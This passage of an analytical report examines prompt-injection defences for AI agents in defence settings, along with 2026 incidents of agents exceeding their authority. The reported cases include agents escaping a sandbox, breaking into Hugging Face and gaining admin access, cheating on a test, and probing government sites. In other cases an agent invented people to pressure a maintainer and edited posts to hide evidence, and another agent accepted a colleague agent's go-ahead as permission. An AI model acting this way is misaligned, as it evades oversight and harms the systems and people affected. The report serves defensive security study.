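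| Planted texts that the model reads | Chance of at least one success at 4% | At 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 2% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 63% |

Training nearly eliminates the risk from an attacker who plants ten texts, but an attacker who plants 500 is still more likely than not to succeed. Getting a model on a closed network to read 500 planted texts would be hard, but a state that wants to disrupt supplies can keep trying for years at little cost and with little risk that anyone will trace the texts.

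The harm from a successful attack varies even more than its likelihood. An officer who gets a bad summary of a supply manual may lose ten minutes, whereas a message that reveals the date of an operation could get people killed. An attack success rate of 0.2 percent may be acceptable for an assistant that only drafts text, but far too high for one that can send messages outside the headquarters. Better training lowers the rate for both assistants, but the second can still send such a message when an attack succeeds.

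## Assistant designs that separate reading from acting

Training and filters make a model less likely to follow planted instructions, but the model still has the tools to carry them out. Since 2023, researchers have developed designs that remove those tools from the part of the assistant that reads untrusted text. OpenSSH similarly divides a login between a worker and a monitor. An assistant is harder to divide because its user often wants untrusted text to affect what the assistant does next.

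### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed building an assistant from two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can call tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other outside text, and has no tools. Developers should assume that an attacker may take over the quarantined model at any moment. The controller passes work between the models and runs the tools.

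In Willison's example, a user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email and assigns the result a name, VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller puts the email into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as VAR2.
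5. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the user reads a summary that the privileged model never received.

Free text from the quarantined model must never reach the privileged one, because a summary can carry an injection just as the original can. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model only sorts a text into fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it on.

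Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets a stranger's text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The design also fails if users paste such text into their requests, since the privileged model trusts everything in those requests. Officers who work from reports all day will probably do this often.

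### CaMeL: a program whose data carry permissions

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another gap. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address. The privileged model makes the right plan without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to find the address in them. Text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, so the assistant follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

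The researchers' system, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of the language Python.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model whenever a step needs something extracted from a document.
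3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Values inherit tags, so an address taken from an email still counts as coming from that email.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It might fetch emails freely but send them only to recipients the policy trusts, and ask the user about anyone else.

The researchers call these tags capabilities. Hardy's capabilities are instead references that grant access to a file, but both kinds let software check whose authority a program is acting on.

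The design also benefits privacy, because the privileged model never receives the documents. A customer could rent a powerful privileged model in the cloud and run a smaller quarantined model on its own machines. This would help less on a secret network, where an officer's request may itself be secret.

### FIDES: labels on every tool call

CaMeL's planner writes its program before any document is opened. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner adjust its plan as it works. FIDES gives every tool result a secrecy label and a trust label, and keeps a combined label, called the join, for everything in the planner's context.

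When a result arrives, FIDES compares its label with the label of the context. If the result would not make the context more secret or less trusted, the planner reads it directly. Otherwise FIDES stores the result in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool unread, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it. Opening it gives the whole context the variable's label, which may block later actions.

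FIDES checks each tool call against two kinds of rule. An action with consequences may go ahead only if trusted text led to it, and data may be sent only to people allowed to read it. A policy can treat parts of a call differently, for example by requiring a trusted source for a message's recipient but letting the body come from a web search.

The planner can also limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner receives only the answer "yes". It then has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into a variable, and passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it. A policy can allow this because the emails' authors controlled only one bit of the planner's input.

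FIDES blocks forbidden copying of data, but an observer could still infer information from the sequence of tool calls. Costa and colleagues considered a rule against such inferences too restrictive, since it would forbid almost any outward action once the assistant had read something secret. This gap could be significant at a headquarters, because a supplier who sees an unusual run of orders may guess that an operation is coming even if no secret text has left the network.

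### Type-directed separation

Jacob and colleagues built their design around restricted answers of this kind. The quarantined model may pass the privileged model whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list that a developer wrote in advance. It can combine several of these in one record, but software limits the length of any list it sends so that an attacker can't use the list to encode a message.

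In one test, an agent shops online, where anyone can plant text in a product review. The quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median scores and the number of reviews. A planted command can distort the scores of its own review but can't reach the privileged model as text. With many reviews, one distorted score barely moves the median.

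Fixing software from a bug report is harder because most of the useful information is in ordinary language. The quarantined model reduces the report to a fault type, an estimated repair scope, and a list of file and line numbers. A planner that has not read the report uses this record to write three repair plans. A judge that has read the report picks the best plan and returns only its number.

### One request under both designs

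Suppose the logistics officer asks the headquarters' six-tool assistant to summarise this week's partner reports and then order the parts they mention. One report contains planted text.

In a single-model design, the search tool puts the reports directly into the context of the model that holds all six tools. The planted text can alter the summary, change an order, or make the model search the shared files and send a colleague what it finds. The depot's software checks only whether the officer may order parts.

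A separated design handles the request in five steps:

1. The planner receives the officer's request and writes a plan: find the reports, summarise them, list the parts, order the parts.
2. The controller runs the search and stores the reports in a variable marked untrusted.
3. The quarantined model writes a summary, which the controller displays to the officer.
4. The quarantined model lists the parts, each as a number from the depot's catalogue and a quantity.
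5. The controller checks each order against the policy before it goes to the depot.

| Part of the system | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The request and the names of variables | Propose tool calls |
| Quarantined model | The reports and the planner's questions | Return a summary or a list |
| Controller | All the data, which it handles by fixed rules | Run a call, refuse it or refer it to the officer |
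| Officer | The summary and any order the controller refers | Approve or reject |

The planted text can't trigger a message or a search of the shared files, because neither is in the plan. It can still put a wrong part or quantity on the list, and the four designs handle that error differently:

| Design | What happens to a wrong part on the list |
|---|---|
| Dual-model pattern | The order goes through, because nothing tracks where the list came from |
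| CaMeL | The interpreter traces the list to the reports, and a policy can require the officer's approval |
| FIDES | The trust rule stops the order, unless the policy accepts catalogue numbers from untrusted text |
| Type-directed separation | The order goes through if the part is in the catalogue and the quantity is within the permitted range |

### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers have measured the cost of these designs mainly on AgentDojo and on tests of their own:

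| Design and test | Tasks completed without it | With it | Attacks that succeeded without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | 61.9% | 30.9% | 41.5% | 0% |
| FIDES, AgentDojo | 84% | 50% | 152 attacks | None |
| Type-directed, shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Type-directed, scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Type-directed, bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

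The CaMeL figures come from Hu and colleagues, who limited CaMeL's planner to three retries of a failed program, instead of ten, to reduce computation. They report CaMeL's original result as about 35 percent. The FIDES task-completion figures are averages over AgentDojo's four environments, using GPT-4o.

Separation did not reduce task success in shopping and scheduling, where the planner needs little more than a few numbers or time slots. It reduced the number of successful repairs in bug fixing by about a third, and task success fell further on AgentDojo's mixed office, travel and banking tasks.

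Part of the loss comes from models handling variables clumsily, and that part shrinks as models improve. With the label checks switched off, FIDES came within 6.3 percent of an ordinary agent when both used o1, a stronger reasoning model that is now old. The rest comes from the rules. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trust rule forbids. Even a better model can't complete those tasks without someone's approval.

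Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons flatter the undefended agent. Products such as GitHub Copilot already ask the user before taking consequential steps, so a fair test should count the interruptions. They measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent finished without asking anyone, using the model o3-mini:

| Agent | Tasks finished with no approval |
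|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Prudentia extends FIDES by giving the planner the labels and rules, so that it can look for a way to do the task without breaking the rules. It can also ask the user to endorse a document once instead of approving every action that follows from it. For an email that lists ten jobs, the user would give one endorsement instead of ten approvals.

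Endorsing a partner report is convenient for an officer, but it lets any sentence in the report trigger orders, including sentences the officer skimmed or never saw. Approving ten orders one at a time is tedious, but the officer can check each one. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that a person will catch every attack. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that makes this doubtful: users approve about 93 percent of the permission requests from its coding agent, and pay less attention as the requests pile up.

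### 649 attacks on OpenClaw

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tried to separate the effect of isolation from the effect of a restricted format. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents. They took 22,899 different injections from an earlier public contest and ran them against a single agent that summarised emails and could also send them. The agent used the model gpt-5-mini and resisted all but 649, or 2.8 percent. Cheng and Tsao then ran those 649 against three defended versions:

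| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that writes its summary in a fixed format | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, one that reads and one that can send | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents with the fixed format between them | 0 | 0% |

Dividing the tools helped far more than the format did. A reader with no sending tool can't send an email, however persuasive the injection.

The baseline is narrow. The 649 attacks all succeeded against one model in one arrangement, and contestants wrote them to attack other assistants, not a pair of agents. Models are partly random, so some of the attacks would probably have failed if Cheng and Tsao had run the undefended agent again. Nobody adapted an attack to the new design, and the study doesn't measure how well the divided agents did their ordinary work. The job was also easy to protect. An agent that only summarises emails doesn't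 need a sending tool, so least privilege alone would also have stopped these attacks.

The sending agent was only partly isolated because its input included a free-text summary. In the full version, injected material got into 63.7 percent of the summaries. The sending agent ignored that material every time, but no rule prevented it from acting on it. Type-directed separation would have removed the summary.

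### When the planner needs to read

Nobody can plan the steps for some requests without first reading the document involved. For example, a division may email the headquarters an order, and the officer may ask the assistant to carry it out. Costa and colleagues found that in 5 percent of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10 percent of its travel tasks, the right steps depended on what the tools returned. The share was about 43 percent for banking and for the messaging service Slack.

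Restricted answers are enough for some of these tasks. The headquarters could have the quarantined model classify each incoming order as a request for parts, a change of schedule or something else, with a fixed plan for each type. Unusual orders would go to a person.

Hu and colleagues try a looser approach, which they describe as compression, in Twin Agent. An exploring agent reads everything but can't take privileged actions. A safe agent takes those actions without reading the untrusted text. At each step the exploring agent can send the safe agent a short hint, of at most 100 characters in the software tests. The exploring agent already has the safe agent's record of work, so the hint needs to contain only what is missing from it.

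A separated agent fixed none of the bugs when its two sides could not communicate. Twin Agent, which passes hints between them, fixed 62.5 percent, compared with 61.2 percent for an undefended agent, but cost about twice as much per task. None of the standard injections succeeded.

The protection assumes that short injections rarely fool a strong model, since no rule excludes them. Hu and colleagues tested this assumption with an attack designed for Twin Agent. They took complete control of the exploring agent and used it to pass on hints that another model had optimised. The attack succeeded in 11 of 232 tasks (4.7 percent). It never succeeded again when they reran those 11 tasks five times each, but an attacker with many tries could still expect an occasional success. A hundred characters is also enough for a false fact, such as a wrong destination for a shipment.

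### Wrong data in the right form

If a partner report lists 400 pumps instead of 40, no design described here can detect the false number, because both are valid quantities. Jacob and colleagues state that their design does not prevent deception.

Developers can still limit the damage. The controller can cap the quantity in any order based on an outside report, or require two independent reports before it orders anything expensive. It can also show the officer the sentence that each order came from. The officer then compares one number with one sentence, which is easier than spotting a hidden command in a long report. A false report that looks genuine would still get through, as it would have in an office that used paper records.

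### Someone has to write the policy

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write security policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary people can do this, since he still has trouble with one cloud company's permission settings. Type-directed separation moves this work to developers. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find a record format that worked for bug fixing, and a new kind of task would need a new format.

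A headquarters has some advantages over a private user. It already has classification labels, address lists, a parts catalogue and officers with defined spending powers, and an administrator can write one policy for everyone. But the policy depends on those records being accurate. If half the addresses are out of date, staff will face constant requests for approval and will learn to approve them without reading them.

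*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) applies several separated designs to ten kinds of agent, from simple assistants for a computer's own functions to software engineering agents. It argues that developers should give up some generality. According to an extract in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, agents that can do anything are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. It is therefore more useful to ask which limited agents can do worthwhile work safely. An assistant restricted to the menu of task types suggested earlier for the headquarters would be one such agent.

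### Planners and tools that deserve no trust

CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all assume that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy. If a flaw in training makes the planner issue a wrong instruction, the instruction still looks legitimate because it came from a trusted component. A tool with a hostile description would also count as trusted.

Jing instead treats the agent itself as the attacker. The design applies separation of duties across four components. A planner drafts an action, and a gate with fixed rules allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor carries out only what the gate has passed, and an auditor reviews the records. The gate is ordinary software, which avoids a weakness of designs in which agents approve one another's requests.

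When Jing ran commands directly, 98.3 percent of 117 disguised dangerous commands succeeded, compared with 7.7 percent with the whole system in place. Without the operating system's sandbox, which limits what a program can access, 30.8 percent succeeded, so the sandbox accounted for about a quarter of the improvement. The system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks because the gate and the sandbox applied different rules about which folders the agent could write to.

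The faults Jing found during development may be more useful to an assessor than the totals. In an early version, the gate approved a description of an action, so an attacker could swap the file between approval and execution. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to the exact contents of the file. Another version let an agent use the same approval twice. The audit log also lost up to 31 percent of its records when eight processes wrote to it at once. Tests revealed all of these faults, which a design review had missed.

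Some tools are hard to control even when nobody has tampered with them. A shell command can start other programs, read hundreds of files and contact outside servers, and its wording may not reveal any of this. FlowSh, by Kim and colleagues, is a shell that watches what a command does instead of trying to predict it:

1. It runs the command in a sandbox and records every file the command opens and every server it contacts.
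2. It joins the labels of all those sources into one label for the command.
3. It keeps changes to files in a temporary layer until the command ends, then applies them if the policy allows it. Otherwise it asks the user.
4. It checks each network request before sending it, because nobody can recall data that a server has received.

The labels stay attached to the files, so later commands that read them inherit the same restrictions. On office-style work, FlowSh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On a set of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. None of the attacks succeeded in 19 cases, even when Kim and colleagues let the attacker dictate the model's output after the injection. The single label per command is cautious and causes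 some needless requests, because a file counts as read if the command merely opens it.

### Use in defence products

The public accounts of GenAI.mil and ChatGPT Mil cover features, impact levels and data handling, but not whether the model that reads an uploaded file is separate from any model that can call tools. It is therefore unclear whether either product uses one of these designs.

Google and Microsoft, which produced much of this research, are among the eight companies with agreements for classified networks. CaMeL comes from Google, and FIDES, Prudentia and FlowSh come largely from Microsoft. The Department of Homeland Security helped fund the research on type-directed separation. These connections do not show that the designs are in use outside research.

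GenAI.mil may not have needed such a design so far, because an assistant with no connection to email or other programs has few actions to separate from its reading. It will need one when the department connects it to email or supply systems. Before then, an authorizing official could ask the vendor for a full trace of one request that involves an outside document, and check whether any model that received the document's text could also send a message or place an order.

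## Agents that exceed their authority and the controls on them

Designs that separate reading from acting keep untrusted text away from an assistant's tools, but most trust the model that plans the work. That model can misuse its authority even when nobody has misled it, because the quickest way to finish a task may be one the user would have forbidden.

Suppose a logistics officer tells an agent to get 40 pumps to a unit by Friday. The depot's software rejects the order because anything over 25 pumps needs a second officer's approval. The agent might split the order into two orders of 20, which its own permissions allow, or it might find the second officer's password in a shared file and use it to approve the order. In both cases the agent would get around the approval rule even though none of the documents it read were forged.

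### Two causes of misuse

An investigator who finds the two orders of 20 pumps has to work out why the agent placed them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a framework for such investigations. It covers faults in the system itself, such as its training data, as well as outside influences such as prompt injection and plain errors such as misreading a request. The cause matters because some defences work only against outsiders:

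| Defence | An outsider's text misled the agent | The agent overstepped by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Injection filter | May catch the text | Has nothing to catch |
| Trust labels | Block actions that follow from outside text | Allow the action, because every source was trusted |
| Narrow permissions | Limit what the text can set off | Limit what the agent can do, unless it finds more |

A model that gets better at resisting planted instructions can still get worse at staying within its task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resists such instructions far better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but on September 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks plant malicious code in software that others install. This may be because a model trained to ignore distractions also persists longer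 when something blocks its task.

### OpenAI's agents and government websites

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reported that the agents had read public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and public Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or non-public information, and no changes to the SEC's data or systems. Most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research.

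Transluce, an outside lab that investigates AI systems, found the more serious episode. It reported that agents had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site that publishes civil rights data. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 200,000 requests to the site on June 17, including one crude attempt to get past its filters. The department found no effect on its website or databases.

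Apparently nobody had given these agents a hacking task. Their requests match a question from a public test of web research. The question asks which of four southern states had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of race-related harassment.

Cable and colleagues also found failed attempts on Library and Archives Canada by agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911, though they did not confidently attribute those to OpenAI. Other agents probed sites belonging to the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, and five states, sometimes violating the sites' usage policies. The researchers found no case of an agent obtaining non-public information.

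According to the summary of *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might unintentionally intrude on government systems. The OpenAI agents came from outside the government, so the episode is weak evidence of how often an assistant inside a government network would exceed its authority, but an ordinary factual question was apparently enough to start the episode.

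### The other incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents had gone much further in July, during internal tests of their hacking ability. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how they escaped a sandbox that was meant to have no internet access. They could install software there through an internal OpenAI package service, which did have internet access. The agents first used the service to leave messages for one another, then found flaws that let them reach the internet through it, which made it a confused deputy.

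From there they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for its production systems, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI's customer data was unaffected.

The agents were looking for answers to their test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they had read that the test also checked the method. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the break-in gained them nothing.

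The two causes of misuse can also combine when one agent exceeds its authority and another follows its instructions. One agent paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems looked unauthorised. A second agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline on a message board, and the first treated this as permission, although the second had no right to give it. Other agents saw the message board and refused to take part.

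In the other cases that summer, the agents did not need to break out:

| Incident | How the agents got access | Boundary crossed | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests | They exploited unknown flaws | From a sandbox to OpenAI's research systems, the internet and Hugging Face | Credentials, limited private data, control of servers |
| AISI's test | AISI deliberately allowed internet access | From a simulated network to real people and online services | No real-world harm found |
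| A test by Irregular, a security firm | A configuration error left the internet open | From a fictional target to a real website with the same name | Credentials for the site, with no known effect beyond its own data |
| German wiki | The site was open to communal editing | From the agents' own tasks to a public website | About 17,000 unwanted posts |

AISI ran its test 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

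According to OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026), AISI told the agents which networks were off limits, but not how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also exceeded their authority in runs where they had everything they needed.

OpenAI did not disclose every incident promptly. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, September 2026) reported that the company had stayed quiet about the wiki for weeks. Outside researchers published the case first, and the company then promised a framework for reporting such behaviour (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*). Days later, researchers said that the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue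 AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). An authorizing official who relied on the vendor to report incidents would have learned about these late.

### Permissions granted and permissions obtainable

Let G be the set of permissions that an operator grants an agent, and let O be the set of permissions that the agent could obtain by starting from G. The second set includes whatever the agent could reach through software flaws, passwords left in files, other programs that act for it, or people it persuades. Every granted permission is also obtainable, so:

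G ⊆ O

AISI's internet access was in G. The access that OpenAI's agents gained through the package service was in O but not in G. Least privilege sets G directly but affects O only indirectly, because O also depends on flaws in the surrounding systems and on the model's skill. A vendor can therefore enlarge O by delivering a stronger model, even if the operator changes no permissions.

AISI tested AI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

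GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so we can be 95 percent confident that its true success rate under these conditions is at least 78 percent.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A headquarters with a security team and working safeguards should fare better. Even so, no model had completed an earlier AISI simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. An official who approved a sandbox that month based on tests with the models then available would need to test it again.

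### What confinement is still worth

Least privilege can still be valuable when a model can break out of its confinement, though the case of OpenAI's sandbox seems to suggest otherwise. In an August letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states faulted the company for failing to confirm that the sandbox was isolated. OpenAI says that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents combined flaws nobody had known about. Testing can't rule out unknown ways out of a sandbox, even when it shows that the known ones are closed.

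Confinement still makes misuse slower. An agent that already has a message tool can misuse it with a single call, and the call looks normal. An agent without one has to break something first, which takes time and produces activity that has no innocent explanation. Suppose a break-out takes T hours, and a security team notices such activity after m hours on average, with detection equally likely at every moment. Then:

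chance of finishing unnoticed = e^(−T/m)

With T set to 5.3 hours, the length of the quickest Zero Energy run, and three seconds for a single tool call, the chances are:

| Average time to notice | Break-out | Misuse of a granted tool |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Less than 0.01% | 99.8% |
| 2 hours | 7% | Almost 100% |
| 11 days | 98% | Almost 100% |

The last row resembles OpenAI's experience. Its agents regained internet access on July 8, and an alert led to their discovery on July 19. Confinement gives defenders time to respond, but they have to use it. An OpenAI team had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. The people who handled an outage in July did not understand the significance of these signs, and they rebuilt the package service and restarted the tests.

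Least privilege also reduces the number of programs an agent can attack. The worker in OpenSSH can reach only a small monitor. OpenAI instead connected its sandboxes to a large shared service that had its own internet access. A headquarters could copy the software an agent needs into the sandbox beforehand and leave out the connection, so that the agent couldn't reach such a service to exploit it.

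Most agents also don't use all the access they could obtain. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This is good news for ordinary users, but OpenAI made the measurement itself, and instructions can't block an agent that disregards them.

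### The joint guidance

Five governments set out their shared advice on agents on May 1, 2026, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with two US agencies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They sort the risks into five classes:

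| Risk class | What can go wrong | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker impersonates it | A procurement agent can change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Software checks a permission once and keeps relying on the answer | A customer-support agent uses a start-up approval after an attacker has taken over one of its components |
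| Behaviour | An agent reaches its goal in an unintended way, or conceals what it did | An agent turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | A fault spreads through connected agents | One agent invents a result and others accept it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which step caused an error | Several agents each handle part of a wrong payment |

In the procurement example, the agent has more privilege than it needs, and the organisation reviews its permissions only when installing it. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output and trust its actions. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow therefore gains that trust as well as the agent's authority.

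The agencies recommend several controls that would interrupt this sequence, though some do less against an agent that oversteps by itself.

**Each agent gets a distinct identity**, with its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a registry, and the system refuses any agent that isn't listed. The agent proves its identity again before each privileged call and also proves that it is running unmodified code. These measures make the procurement agent harder to impersonate, but they would not stop the headquarters' agent from splitting its pump order, since its identity is genuine and its code is unmodified. Identity checks also fail when an agent finds someone else's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did.

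With a **permission check at every call**, a central service decides on each request when the agent makes it. But each of the two orders for 20 pumps would pass. To catch them, the depot's software would have to add up everything the agent had ordered for that unit.

**People choose which actions need human approval.** The agencies' examples are system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. An agent that could make this choice itself might classify its own shortcut as routine and take it without approval.

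**Logs that agents can't alter.** The agencies would run agents in enclaves with no write access to logs, so software outside the agent would have to write them. Any request to delete a log would be held until a person had reviewed it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that investigators also have access to system documentation and information about the agent's tools.

So far, agents seem to have had little success at destroying records of what they did. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases in which agents clearly went against their users' intentions, had 44 entries at one update. Agents both overstepped and deceived in 25 of them, but none took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence. The agent in AISI's worst case edited its earlier public posts to make them look harmless, which is a good reason to keep a copy of the record where the agent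 can't reach it. The length of the logs is a more immediate problem. The agencies acknowledge that reviewers can miss important entries because agents' logs are long and repetitive.

Their most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out nearly all uses that give an agent consequential authority on a secret network. They also say never to grant agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

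The agencies are more flexible elsewhere, recommending "graduated autonomy", in which an operator slowly gives an agent more independence and takes some back after failures. It is unclear how far that process can go if an agent may never do sensitive work. The restriction on sensitive work probably applies until security practice matures, as the guidance says in its conclusion. The guidance also makes more than a hundred recommendations without ranking them, so an organisation with a small security team has to decide for itself what to do first.

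### The Army's agents as human operators

Army Cyber Command is already using agents for sensitive work. Lawrence reported that it set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with nearly a dozen civilians and service members under a colonel. The task force began with a few roles, including exploitation analyst and data engineer. By October it had planned an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents and was sharing its tools with other military cyber organisations.

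"We're treating each one of these agents just like a human operator," said Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command. The command treats new agents as beginners with few permissions and loosens the limits as they learn. It based those limits on its people's experience running, defending and attacking networks.

A second effort, Project Griffin, is meant to provide a whole set of agents to defend the Army's networks. More than 100 companies applied, and the Army narrowed them to ten and then to two, which it planned to name on October 16. Task Force Secure, another unit in Eubank's command, is to run the system.

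Army Cyber Command and the allied agencies agree on giving agents few permissions at first and gradually adding more. They disagree about the kind of work agents should do, because defending a military network is not low-risk. The agencies also warn that governance designed for people does not always suit agents. How well Eubank's comparison with managing people holds depends on which management practices are applied to agents.

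The vetting used for soldiers works poorly for AI agents. Investigators who clear a soldier examine the same person who will later do the job, but an agent's record applies only to one version of a model with one set of tools, so the command would have to start a new record after an upgrade. The record also comes from a period when the agent was tightly restricted, and staying within its authority then is weak evidence of how it will behave with more access.

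Agents have an advantage over recruits because the Army can test them on far more cases. An agent could complete 30,000 representative tasks in simulation, and if it never overstepped its authority, that would be enough to support a rate of overstepping below 1 in 10,000. However, models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test.

Deterrence hardly works on AI agents. A soldier who misuses secret files can go to prison, whereas an agent has no career or freedom to lose. Retraining may change its later behaviour, but there is little reason to think the prospect of retraining restrains it beforehand. However, the threat of prison did not stop Chelsea Manning or Jack Teixeira, and an agent has no debts or grievances for a foreign intelligence service to exploit.

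Agents also work much faster than the people whose rules they inherit. A person sending one request every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 69 days to send the 200,000 requests to the Department of Education's site. A supervisor who checks a new analyst's work every evening may catch a bad habit early, but an agent could repeat the same mistake thousands of times before that check.

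The largest difference is that many agents may be copies of one model. Suppose 50 human operators each have an independent 1 percent chance of misusing their access in some unusual situation. Compare them with 50 copies of a model that has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw which the same situation would trigger in every copy:

| | 50 people | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that fail | 0.5 | 0.5 |
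| Chance that at least one fails | 39% | 1% |
| Chance that all fail together | Practically zero | 1% |
| Chance that both members of a pair fail | 0.01% | 1% |

Identical copies of an agent look more reliable most of the time, but when they fail, they all fail at once and no colleague is left to notice. Real copies vary somewhat because they see different text and their output is partly random. Still, a Cyber Protection Team made up entirely of one vendor's agents would have too little independent judgement. Using different models and keeping some people on the team would both help.

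### Human approval and the speed of defence

AISI's worst case is good evidence for human approval. The software project's maintainer rejected the malicious code despite pressure from invented people, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI thought the margin was narrow in several cases because the defense depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

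Users of Anthropic's coding agent pay less attention to its requests for approval as the requests pile up. This is more worrying than their 93 percent approval rate, which doesn't alone prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been reasonable.

Evidence from other security work supports this, though less directly. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reported on two simulated attacks by CISA. Staff at a water facility quickly spotted and blocked theirs, but a government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. The difference suggests that training and clear responsibility matter, and that a headquarters shouldn't assume its reviewers will perform as well as the best.

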